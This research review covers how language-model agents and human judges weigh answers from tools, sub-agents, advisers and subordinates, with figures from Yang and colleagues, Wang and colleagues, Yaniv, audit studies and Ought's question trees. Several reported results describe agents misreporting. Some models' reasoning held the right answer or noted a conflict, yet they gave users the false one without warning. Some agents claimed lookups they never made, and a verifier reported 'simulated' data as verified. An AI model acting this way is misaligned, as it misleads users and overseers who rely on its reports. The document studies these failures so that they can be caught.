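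These figures understate how readily the agents believed the reports, because a summary can leave out a claim that the agent believes. For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also give results with accurate reports, and those models' summaries included the true headline claim 68% of the time. With false reports, the same models passed on the false claim 39% of the time. If a false claim is as likely to be worth mentioning as a true one, they passed on a little over half of the false claims they would have mentioned if those claims had been true.

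The column for documents the model got right on its own is based on few cases, and its average has a margin of error from 15% to 41%. It also counts some things the models can't have known, because a few of the new papers have titles that more or less state the finding, such as *Human ticklishness is a widespread, culturally shared and bodily organized sensory experience*.

In a second sub-agent test, models could not leave the claim out. Seven models answered four-choice questions about long texts using a report of eight to ten sentences, one of which the researchers had altered to support a wrong option. The models chose that option 94.7% of the time, and 91.9% of the time on questions they had answered correctly in at least two of three tries without a report.

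Deferring was mostly the right policy, even though those rates look alarming. The models answered 40.3% of the questions correctly without the report and 99.2% with accurate reports, while guessing would get 25%. A model that guessed afresh on each try would get at least two of three right on about 16% of the questions, so some of the apparent knowledge that the report displaced was luck. A parent that knows a text this poorly can't catch a false report by thinking harder, and needs a second reader or the passage itself.

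When an answer depends on two returns, their errors combine. Six models worked on 54 problems that required finding a literary fact, looking up its value in a table and doing a calculation with that value. They used a sub-agent for the fact and code for the calculation, and got 98.8% right when both returns were correct and 26.2% when both were false.

### Knowing the right answer and reporting the wrong one

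For questions in the search task whose answers never change, false results displaced 54% of the answers the models could give alone. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading the altered results.

In the code task, the four OpenAI models solved 85% to 94% of the problems correctly without running code, but abandoned 49% to 60% of those correct answers when the code executor returned a different one. Muse Glimmer abandoned 4.7% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 7.1%, so using tools doesn't inevitably lead to heavy deference.

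Agents did use easy checks when they were available. They adopted 15% of the results with a reversed sign, compared with 56% of those with the right sign. They also adopted 13% of false sums, compared with 57% of false logarithms. As in Elga's example of the $280 dinner share, a rough expectation was enough to reject an absurd figure.

The source of the number mattered even more. Six models adopted the wrong result 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor and 1.8% of the time when the user stated it. Some of this gap may come from the instructions, because the tool version told the agent to use the tool to solve the problem. For sub-agent reports, adoption was about the same whether the report came from a tool or from the user, so the effect doesn't apply to every kind of return.

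Agents often made more tool calls when the results they received were false, especially in the code task, which suggests that they had noticed something wrong. Yang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence in the reasoning of six models, counting only runs in which the agent finally gave the false answer. Qwen's models provide their full reasoning, while OpenAI's and Google's provide only summaries, and often not even those.

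| Model and task | Runs examined | Reasoning mentioned a conflict | Reasoning contained the right answer | Answer warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, code | 355 | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 173 | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, code | 368 | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, search | 731 | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 670 | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
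| GPT-5.4 mini, search | 418 | 14.6% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-30B did 900 runs of the code task with the milder errors. In 259 of them, its reasoning contained the right number but it gave the user the wrong one. The conflict figures are probably somewhat too high, because the model that labelled the reasoning also counted remarks about rounding and formatting as conflicts, and in a check on search runs it labelled more conflicts than human readers did. The figures for right answers don't depend on these labels.

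Across all 14 models, about 4% of the false answers in the search and code tasks came with a warning. The rate was 1.5% without Muse Glimmer, which warned the user in about half of its false search answers. The researchers didn't do this analysis for the sub-agent task, so it's unclear whether the agents doubted the false summaries they passed on.

In a tree, the parent would never see that doubt. Each reply could have a separate field for the worker to report that it got a different result itself, but a model that leaves out its doubts when writing to a user may leave this field empty too.

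### Remedies and their cost when the tool is right

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models: check the return against your own knowledge before answering ("compare"), make one substantially different follow-up check when a return conflicts with that knowledge ("verify"), or tell the user about conflicting evidence ("disclose"). For each tool, the table gives the models' accuracy when returns were correct and how often they adopted false ones.

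| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, accuracy with correct returns | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Web search, adoption of false returns | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy with correct returns | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption of false returns | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy with correct returns | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
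| Code executor, adoption of false returns | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption of the sub-agent's false claims the most, by about 10 points, but it also reduced adoption of true claims by about 4 points. If accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one are equally bad, the instruction is worth using only when more than about 31% of the reports are false. In the search task, nearly all of the harm came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy with correct returns fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, apparently because it often answered without using the search results at all. The other five models hardly changed.

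The researchers recommend the verify instruction because it reduced adoption on average with almost no loss of accuracy. For sub-agents, though, adoption fell by 18 points in GPT-OSS-20B and 15 in Muse Glimmer but rose by 7 in Qwen3-30B and 3 in Gemma 4 31B.

The experiment also made a second check unlikely to succeed. A repeated call to the sub-agent returned the same stored summary, and a new search returned results with the same false answer. An agent that read the same false claim twice could take it as confirmation. In the code task, though, an agent could have found the fault by running 1 + 1, which would have returned something like 2.6 because the software scaled every number. A node worker whose second child makes mistakes independently of the first should benefit more from checking than these figures suggest.

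For search, Yang and colleagues also attached labels to the false results and told the models to consider them. A label of "low" reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, and "high" left it at 74.9%. With numeric labels, adoption was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. Naming the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X had a similarly small effect. When the prompt didn't tell the models to consider the labels, none had a statistically clear effect. Under the rule, a worker would discard almost everything from a source that is right one time in ten. By contrast, Kumaran and colleagues' Gemma responded strongly to its adviser's stated accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested the labels only on false results, so we don't know how much a "low" label would reduce adoption of correct ones.

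Post-training did little better. The researchers trained three open models on search tasks by several methods, then tested them on new questions. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same false return and taught the model to prefer the one that resisted it. It reduced adoption of false returns by 1 to 5 points and accuracy with correct returns by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Rewarding correct answers under both true and false returns kept accuracy almost unchanged but reduced adoption in only one of the models. Training on examples of successful runs, including some in which a model had resisted a false return, raised GPT-OSS-20B's adoption by 10 points and lowered its accuracy by 9. The training sets were small, with 327 pairs for the first method and 258 runs for the last, so larger ones might do better.

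The final remedy changes the model's internal state. After the first return in the code task, a simple classifier reading that state could tell correct returns from false ones almost perfectly in three models, even though the models had accepted both. While the model is writing, the remedy adds a multiple of the average difference between the states after correct and false returns. A small multiple reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with false returns from 23% to 29%, without harming its accuracy with correct ones. The same multiple in Gemma 4 31B reduced adoption by only 3 points, and its accuracy with false returns fell from 17% to 7%. The largest multiple reduced Qwen's adoption to 3%, but left its accuracy with correct returns at only 10%.

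### Where errors enter long runs

Tests like these plant one false return and check the final answer soon after. Longer runs give an error more time to spread. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs from public collections, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. An instance of Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest error that led to the failure, the step where the failure appeared, and any evidence between the two that contradicted the error.

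Errors entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from there to the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 runs. In 37 of those, the error began before the marked step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption and the person had marked the step that acted on it.

About 42% of the original errors were bad decisions by an agent with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as claiming a lookup the agent never did. Another ten runs began with a manager passing its group a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the group worked on the wrong question. In a question tree, the group's answer would look like a child's mistake even though the parent caused it.

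In 68 of the failed runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure showed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input and the agent never mentioned it. In 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Something flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The typical response was a new plan that kept the old belief, so the same loop came back in another form. This matches the Qwen results, where noticing a conflict seldom changed the answer.

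Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the failures. The most direct remedy for 20 runs, the largest group, was to record where each stored fact came from, so that software could reject a subanswer with no source. The researchers based these judgements on records of the runs and didn't rerun any agents with the controls in place.

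The study is also limited to failures, so it can't show how often agents with the same evidence recovered. No people checked the annotations, although the origin Claude chose was within one step of the human-marked one in 59% of the runs. Many of the runs were short, with a median of about ten steps in the larger group.

A text search, which didn't rely on the annotations, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the main agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A parent that received such an answer from a failed child would have no reason to suspect that nobody had worked it out.

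### Returned answers that go unused

An agent can also make too little use of what its helpers return. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as the main agent of a team on 400 problems that required splitting up a task, handing out the parts and combining the results. Another model scored each main agent on these three jobs, using instructions that count both "waiting but ignoring the returned information" and "trusting one helper uncritically despite conflicting evidence" as failures.

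Gao and colleagues don't report how often either failure happened. They found that main agents consistently scored lower on combining results than on splitting up tasks or handing them out, and that weaker models did especially badly at it. The gap was widest for survey articles assembled from several helpers' drafts and for tables filled in from web searches. Because one score covers both failures, a low score could mean that the main agent ignored its helpers or that it believed them too easily.

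In 10 of the 95 failed runs in Wang and colleagues' study, the original error was that an agent misread or dropped information already in its input. The failure showed a median of 8.5 steps after such an error, compared with 5 steps after a fabrication.

SwarmBench says little about a main agent overriding a helper's answer with its own knowledge, because the benchmark's rules largely prevent this. The main agent can't use tools or answer the task itself, and the software hides part of the task from it to limit the influence of what it already knows. A tree designer could adopt the same rules, but the parent would then lose most of its ability to catch a false subanswer.

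Gao and colleagues also gave the main agent notes drawn from earlier runs, including a card for each helper model describing how well it had performed and on what. On four tasks, removing the cards reduced scores by 2.5 points on average, more than removing either of the other two kinds of note. The cards may have mainly helped the agent choose which helper to ask, since the experiment didn't separate that from deciding how far to trust the reply.

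## People given an adviser's or a subordinate's answer

Psychologists' standard experiment on how people treat somebody else's answer is called the judge-adviser system. A person (the judge) estimates a quantity, sees another person's estimate, and then gives a final estimate. The judge is like a node worker that answers a subquestion itself before reading the child's reply.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had 30 undergraduates date 15 historical events this way. In his sample question, the judge guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that an adviser said 1830. Suppose the judge settles on 1885. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser's estimate:

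weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first) = (1885 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.27

A judge who ignored the adviser would score 0, and one who adopted the adviser's guess of 1830 would score 1. The canal opened in 1869, so moving from 1905 to 1885 cut the judge's error from 36 years to 16. Moving halfway to the adviser's guess, to 1867.5, would have cut it to a year and a half, because the judge's first guess was too late and the adviser's was too early.

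The average weight in the experiment was also 0.27. The advisers were other students, whose earlier answers the computer drew at random. They were slightly more accurate than the judges, yet 28 of the 30 judges gave their advice an average weight below one half. Psychologists call this habit egocentric discounting.

### How much weight people give

The founding studies found much the same. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people low, medium or high levels of training in making judgments from a set of cues, then stopped giving them feedback and offered advice. By Yaniv's account, participants moved about 20% to 30% of the way to the adviser. All of them took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap in experience. But even the most experienced took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance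 to reject help completely.

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people give advice and a fourth of what they would pay for it. Judges gave good advisers more weight than poor ones but discounted both. In the first study, the judges learned the correct answer after each question, so they could keep track of who was right. Yaniv got similar results without this feedback in 2004, so judges discount advice whether or not they can track the adviser's record.

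They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Some of this is reasonable, because a surprising result should change an estimate more than an expected one. If a child has been right 17 times out of 20, another right answer raises its record from 85% to 86%, while a mistake lowers it to 81%.

Later studies give a somewhat higher average. Researchers who pooled 346 measurements from 53 articles, covering 17,296 people, found an average weight of 0.39. That may be too high, because their tests suggested that some low results had gone unpublished, and because the usual scoring counts a move away from the advice as 0 instead of a negative number. The average did not clearly vary with the judges' age, sex or how individualistic their culture was.

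The weight judges gave to advice depended most on what they had heard about the adviser. It averaged 0.48 when the description suggested good advice, about 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested poor advice. The last two were too close to tell apart. When the description was neutral, judges also gave more weight to advice on uncertain or subjective matters, such as forecasts of share prices (0.55), than to advice on questions with one correct answer (0.35).

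### What the right weight would be

Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight, but as *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter, explains, that holds only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the judge. In one experiment it describes, the "advice" came from a random number generator and deserved no weight at all. For estimates with independent errors and no bias in one direction, the best weight depends on the typical size of each person's error:

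best weight = (judge's error)² / [(judge's error)² + (adviser's error)²]

An adviser whose errors are half the size of the judge's should get a weight of 0.8, and one whose errors are twice the size should get 0.2. By the same rule, a weight of 0.48 suits an adviser about as accurate as the judge, and 0.32 suits one whose errors are about one and a half times as large. Judges therefore behaved as if advisers with good and bad descriptions differed very little in quality. If the real differences were larger, judges moved too little towards the good advisers and too far towards the bad ones.

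The cost of discounting is smaller than the weights suggest, though. The table gives average errors in Yaniv's first study.

| What the judge answers | Average error |
|---|---|
| Own first estimate | 56.2 years |
| The adviser's estimate | 49.6 years |
| What judges actually answered | 44.8 years |
| The same, with 0.17 more weight on every piece of advice | 43.0 years |

Yaniv chose 0.17 because the best possible weight, calculated from the correct answers, averaged 0.44 instead of 0.27. The extra gain from the best possible weight was so small that it could have been chance. The formula gives a similar result. For two equally accurate people with independent errors, a weight of 0.5 reduces the typical error by 29%, and a weight of 0.27 reduces it by 22%.

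Judges who compromised did better than they would have by always accepting the advice or always overriding it. This is consistent with the rule that a node worker should pick the answer of whoever is more likely to be right, which applies when the worker has to choose one of two answers. A worker can compromise between two dates, but not between two film directors or between yes and no. Bednarik and Schultze's *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes an earlier comparison in which averaging beat choosing the better-looking estimate in most situations. Choosing well requires the judge to know whose estimate is better.

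Compromise can be useful in a tree even when the resulting date matches neither the worker's nor the child's. Suppose a node worker has the correct year for The Shins' formation, 1996, and its child returns 2006. Moving 27% of the way toward the child's answer gives about 1999. If the worker wrongly has 2005 and the child correctly returns 1996, the same weight gives about 2003. Both compromises are wrong, but both are before Paramore's 2004, so the root correctly answers that The Shins formed first. If the other band had formed in 2000, the second compromise would make the root answer wrong.

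### Distance and knowledge

Yaniv's more knowledgeable judges discounted advice more. He split the judges in half by the accuracy of their first estimates, and the more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the others. Two further studies varied how far the advice was from the judge's own estimate. In one, 48 people saw real estimates that the computer had picked from 120 earlier answers, on average 24, 50 or 94 years away from their own. In the other, 76 people saw advice that the computer had made up by moving their own estimate up or down by 15 to 20, 40 to 45 or 70 to 75 years.

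| Judges and advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable, real advice | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable, real advice | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| More knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Less knowledgeable, made-up advice | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

A large disagreement is stronger evidence against the adviser when the judge's own estimate is likely to be close. The less knowledgeable judges couldn't assess advice by its distance from their own estimates, and with real advice they were right not to try. They gave the advice about half the weight and cut their average error by 27%, from 64 years to 47. The more knowledgeable judges, who had less to gain, improved by 6%.

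People may also give little weight to advice that is very close to their own estimate, and they lose little accuracy by ignoring it. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated distances between European capitals, and found that they discounted advice that was either too similar to their own estimate or too different from it.

Yaniv's made-up advice is a useful model of shared errors because it contained almost no information the judge didn't already have. If the judge's first estimate was 60 years off, the advice was a variation on the same mistake. As a result, the average error fell only from 65.6 to 63.4 years. The more knowledgeable judges still gave this advice about as much weight as real advice. They had some sense of when it was misleading, moving 27% to 33% of the way towards it when it pointed towards the truth and 18% to 29% when it pointed away.

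A child that is a copy of its parent falls somewhere between Yaniv's real and made-up advisers. For two equally accurate workers, the gain from averaging is 29% when their errors are uncorrelated, 13% when the correlation is 0.5, and zero when their errors are identical. Agreement between workers whose errors are correlated is also misleading. In the experiments behind *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, people typically started out overconfident, and advice that agreed with them could make them more so.

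### Moving part of the way, or all of it

An average weight of advice of 0.3 can come from everyone moving 30% of the way towards the advice, or from 30% of people adopting it completely while the rest ignore it. The adoption rate would be zero in the first case and 30% in the second.

Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, sorted over 100,000 responses from 49 judge-adviser studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was relatively rare, but the mix varied a great deal between studies and individuals. In some studies, people declined advice more often than they compromised.

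In Yaniv's first study, the weight given to advice varied widely within one group. Judges gave the advice a weight of 0.3 or less in 58% of the 450 responses, 0.4 to 0.6 in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. A designer who assumed that every judge moved 27% of the way toward the advice would be wrong about most answers.

### Why people discount advice

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. Someone who dates the Suez Canal to 1905 may remember a photograph or a school lesson, but sees no reasons for an adviser's answer of 1830. This fits his finding that people who know more, and so presumably remember more reasons, take less advice. It also fits Xie and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT, with its own reasons in view, seldom adopted an opposing answer given without reasons.

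A simpler explanation is anchoring, meaning that people start from the number they already have and stop adjusting too soon. That would explain why they move too little, but not obviously why they move further for an adviser who sounds competent. Anchoring may still contribute, particularly since Yaniv's computer displayed the judge's first estimate next to the advice.

The third possibility is self-regard. People tend to think they are better than others at many things, and they don't like to abandon a decision they have made. Yaniv doubts this mattered much in his studies, because the judges typed their answers in private, didn't have to justify them, and received a bonus for accuracy. He also argues that vanity wouldn't make people adjust so sensibly to their own knowledge and the adviser's quality. These are good arguments that self-regard isn't the whole explanation, but people can adjust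 sensibly and still start from too high an opinion of themselves.

Kumaran and colleagues' results for Gemma bear on the same dispute, at least for models. Gemma favoured its own first answer, a single letter with no reasons attached, but stopped favouring it when the prompt attributed the same letter to another model. Better access to reasons can't explain this, because only the attribution had changed.

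Discounting may also be a sensible precaution, since advisers can mislead, be careless or misunderstand the question. When researchers simulated the evolution of advice-taking, discounting emerged whenever any of these was possible. Children in a question tree usually have no motive to mislead, but they can be careless, and they often have to guess what a subquestion means without its context.

All these accounts except the last imply that people should use advice better if they haven't formed an opinion before seeing others' estimates, and Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that they did. Having no prior opinion is the nearest human equivalent to hiding a model's first answer. But it doesn't follow that a node worker should avoid forming an opinion. People start out giving advice too little weight, so having no opinion moves them in the right direction, whereas Gemma already gave contradicting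 advice too much weight when its first answer was hidden.

### Combining several people's answers

A parent often receives more than one answer, as a manager does from several members of staff. Yaniv describes an experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which groups had to detect a signal. On each trial, the researchers picked one member at random to give the group's answer, based on everyone's responses. Members gave their own response more weight when they answered for the group, even though being picked gave them no new information about who was right.

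People also respond too little to the number of advisers. According to Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, judges give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If that total is 0.3 and everyone is equally accurate and independent, a judge's typical error with two advisers is 73% of what it would be with none, and with eight it is 71%. Weighting everyone equally would reduce it to 58% with two advisers and 33% with eight, so a judge who keeps the total at 0.3 loses nearly all the benefit of the six extra advisers.

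In Xie and colleagues' test, GPT-4 changed its answer more often when two passages contradicted it than when one did, which is an improvement only if the passages come from independent sources.

People may also weigh an expert's answer differently depending on whether it states a fact or recommends an action. *What we ought to do is…* (Harris and Lawson, 2021) compared the two in two experiments with nearly 600 people. On some questions, people were a little more willing to defer to the facts, but the overall difference wasn't significant in either experiment. The comparison is also imperfect because a recommendation can add a claim to the fact. In one pair, an expert stated that the drug MDMA eases depression, and the recommending version added that "we" should decriminalize it, which someone could reject while believing the medical claim. The results are a small argument for asking children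 for facts and leaving recommendations to the parent.

### Audit managers and their juniors

Superiors usually get more from a subordinate than a number. In an audit firm, less experienced auditors examine parts of a company's accounts and write up their work, and managers and partners review it. A reviewer can accept the conclusion, inspect the work behind it or send the work back. In the judge-adviser experiments, judges can accept an estimate fully or partially, but they can't inspect the work behind it or send it back.

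Bamber (1983), in *Expert Judgment in the Audit Team*, treated the problem as one of source reliability, the r in the Bayesian rule. Reviewers do respond to reliability. In *Are There Interactive Effects of Subordinate and Client Competence* (2015), the subordinate auditor's perceived competence influenced the judgments of highly experienced managers, senior managers and partners. The client's perceived competence had no significant effect by itself.

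This is correct for a reviewer who sees only the conclusion, but more doubtful for one who can also see the work. Tan and Jamal (2001) tested the second case with real audit teams in *Do auditors objectively evaluate their subordinates' work?* Each manager worked with two senior auditors, who rank below managers. The firm had rated one senior outstanding and the other average, and had also rated each manager as outstanding or average. The managers evaluated memos by both seniors with the names showing, and later evaluated them again without the names.

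Average managers rated the outstanding seniors' memos higher than the average seniors' memos when the names were showing, but the difference disappeared without the names. The names didn't appear to influence outstanding managers.

Some of this apparent bias could be reasonable, though Tan and Jamal present the test as one of objectivity. If a manager can't fully judge a memo by reading it, the author's record is evidence about errors the manager may have missed. The outstanding managers may have needed that evidence less because they could judge the memos directly. But the average managers found no difference in quality when they couldn't see the names, so either the memos were equally good and the names misled these managers, or the managers couldn't tell the memos apart.

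The managers inspected the work but did not have to use its conclusions or return it for correction. A reviewer who both inspects a memo and uses its conclusion can easily count the author's reputation twice, first by reading the memo more generously and then by trusting its conclusion because the memo seemed good. A node worker could avoid this by checking a child's working without knowing which child wrote it, then applying the child's record once.

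In *A comparison of auditor and non-auditor performance evaluations*, a subordinate's work history influenced how both accountants and other professionals rated new work. If a parent's ratings of its children become the children's record, an early impression can bias later ratings, which then seem to confirm it. This is another reason to estimate r only from questions with verified answers.

Reviewers can also be swayed by information that should make them more careful. Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015) describes an online study of audit reviewers. Some heard that the auditor who prepared the work had found the client's controller (its head of accounting) "extremely pleasant", and others heard that the auditor had found the controller unpleasant and arrogant. The reviewers' recommendations could differ widely as a result. Elga's forecaster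 example suggests that reviewers would do better to ask what the auditor would have concluded without the like or dislike.

In *Auditor Calibration in the Review Process* (2005), reviewers were overconfident in their judgments about errors in audit files even after inspecting the work, and senior auditors were no better calibrated than more junior staff. In the terms of the Bayesian rule, the reviewers' c was too high.

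### Sending the work back

A parent that doubts a child's answer can return the subquestion instead of accepting or discarding the answer, but if it includes its own view, that view may bias the child's next answer. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review* (Wilks, 2002), auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Those who learned the partner's view before evaluating the evidence interpreted individual items as more consistent with that view, and their final judgments agreed with it more.

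This is worse than flattery, because the subordinates' reading of the evidence had shifted too. The partner would see support that looked independent for an opinion the partner had supplied. A node worker runs the same risk if it sends "2006" back to a child with the comment that it thought the answer was 1996. The child's second answer would then be weak evidence for 1996. The worker would do better to repeat the subquestion with any missing context and leave out its own guess.

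Coaching has similar problems. *The Effects of a Supervisor's Active Intervention in Subordinates' Judgments* (2010) summarises earlier findings that an audit supervisor who actively intervenes in a subordinate's judgment distorts that judgment. In the paper's own experiment, some supervisors coached a subordinate before finalising the team's judgment and others didn't. This coaching is closer to sending work back than anything in the judge-adviser studies, although a coach gives guidance, whereas a node worker could just ask again.

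### People and models compared

People and models discount outside answers under some of the same conditions. Knowledgeable judges gave less weight to advice that was far from their own opinion, and the models in ClashEval adopted a planted figure less often the further it was from their own. Judges who knew more took less advice, and models adopted a passage's answer less often when they were more confident in their own.

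The clearest difference between people and models is that people move less when someone contradicts them. People in Yaniv's first study moved 27% of the way to the adviser's answer, when 44% would have been best. Gemma and GPT-4o, advised by a model whose accuracy the prompt stated, lost about two and a half times as much confidence as the rule required. A human parent is therefore more likely than a model to wrongly reject a child's answer, at least when the child is about as good as the parent.

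This comparison is rough because differences between the experiments could also explain the contrast. Yaniv's judges knew only that their advisers were other students, and could compromise between two dates. Kumaran and colleagues' models had to choose between two options, and the researchers inferred the compromise from token probabilities. But both experiments included advice that could be right.

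Adoption rates for planted answers are even harder to compare with weights of advice. Yang and colleagues' agents adopted plausible false search results in 68% of cases, but this doesn't show how much more trusting they were than judges with an average weight of 0.27. All the planted results were wrong, while the judges' advisers were often nearer the truth than the judges. The agents also had to report a name or a figure, which was scored as either adopted or not. In ClashEval, a model that answered 22 mg when its own dose was 20 mg and the planted dose was 24 mg would have counted as giving neither its own answer nor the passage's, although by Yaniv's measure it would have given the passage a weight of 0.5.

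## People working inside a question tree

Unlike the judges and auditors in those studies, Ought's participants worked inside a question tree. Its first sessions, in 2018, used Mosaic, a web app whose scheduler had participants resolve subquestions before anyone returned to the parent question. In seven one-hour sessions, 7 to 10 people at a time worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. One person can answer such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but a tree took at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few. Ought didn't report how often they accepted or overrode a returned answer.

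A parallel experiment, Relay, gives a better idea of how people treat work they inherit. Participants took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles, each leaving notes and code for the next. The others were strangers, so nobody could be confident that the earlier work was free of bugs, and sometimes it wasn't. Writing tests for the subproblems seemed to help. This is the checking option, and it suits code because a participant can run code on a case with a known answer. The evidence that testing helped is thin, since participants solved only 4 of 40 puzzles in 281 attempts, and some of them couldn't have solved the puzzles alone either.

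In 2019, Ought switched from asking people to build answers to asking them to choose between finished ones. A judge who couldn't read the whole text received two answers, one from an honest expert and one from a malicious expert trying to pass off a plausible falsehood. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question started a new contest, in which a different judge decided which expert's reply was the honest one. Each subanswer was therefore another person's choice between an honest expert's reply and a malicious expert's.

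Participants sometimes misread the question or the text and gave a wrong answer, which could let the malicious expert win. Ought's remedy was to give the same subtask to several people and take a vote. The trees also grew too large. One had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and was still unfinished after two months. By then, Ought had not shown that the method worked reliably.

### Judging one step of an argument

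Ought published a simpler experiment in January 2020. A staff member read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The writer had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. They then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true, from a few subclaims and quotes supporting each one. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument. Ought called the result a claim tree and analysed 49 of them, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones.

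The judges gave 2,722 judgments in all. Each saw one step of the argument at a time and never saw the review. Some saw a subclaim with its quotes and rated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the root claim with its subclaims and rated it "assuming all of the subclaims are true".

Under that instruction, the root judges had to rate the root claim as if the subclaims were right, even if one looked wrong to them, and leave the doubt to the judges who had seen the quotes. A node worker usually judges whether a subanswer is right and whether it supports the conclusion together, but here the two were rated separately, so the ratings show where a tree fails.

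The instruction also did little harm in this experiment because the judges had almost no knowledge of their own to use instead. When they saw the root claim without any evidence, their median rating was 50% for true and false claims alike, and they guessed right on only 20 of 51. Under the Bayesian rule, a worker whose own confidence is 50% should accept the answer of any child that is right more than half the time. The same instruction would be bad for a worker that knows The Shins formed in 1996 and gets 2006 from a child.

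### The weakest-link rule

Ought used a formula to combine the ratings, which averaged seven or eight per step in the two-level trees. A step counted as valid if one value taken from its ratings, such as the median or the 25th percentile, was above a threshold. The root claim counted as true only if every step was valid, which Ought described as a weakest-link rule.

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so it looked for high precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. After seeing the data, it chose the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall, the share of true claims that the method accepts, while keeping precision above 80%. The first row of the table shows the result for the two-level trees, and the other rows show other settings.

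| Value taken from each step's ratings | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Median | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

At the best setting, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, and rejected the other 14 true claims. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time.

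The 1st percentile of seven or eight ratings is practically the lowest rating. A two-level tree had about 32 ratings, so one judge who put any step well below 23% could make the whole claim fail. The weakest-link rule in effect applied twice, across the steps and across the judges of each step.

Choosing the settings afterwards also makes the results look better than they are. Judges who guessed without seeing any evidence got a precision of 1.0 under the same procedure, because it accepted only two claims and both happened to be true. For trees with one level, where quotes support the root claim directly, precision was 0.82 and recall 0.36. Ought couldn't tell whether one-level and two-level trees really differed, so the experiment doesn't show that adding a level of subclaims helped.

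The rule has two weaknesses that would matter more in bigger trees. First, it ignores how small doubts add up. A claim that depends on four steps, each 80% likely to be valid, passes as easily as a claim that depends on one, although the chance that all four are valid is only 41% if they are independent. Second, each extra step gives judges another chance to reject something sound by mistake. If they pass a valid step 90% of the time, a true claim with four steps gets through 66% of the time, and one with twenty steps gets through 12% of the time. Ought hoped to reach trees five levels deep, which would have far more than twenty steps.

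### Missing evidence

Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. The average rating was above 50% for most steps, even for claims that the experts had written to be false, so a low percentile of the ratings worked better than the average, which would have let more false claims through.

With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones, by Ought's count. Ought read the trees for these errors and found that for 8 of the 9 false claims, the judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing.

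One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The claim was false, because the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's artistic view of history. The four subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics, emphasized its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. A reader who assumes all four are true will probably accept the root claim. But all four can be true while the root claim is false, so a judge who had checked each one against the review could still have made this mistake.

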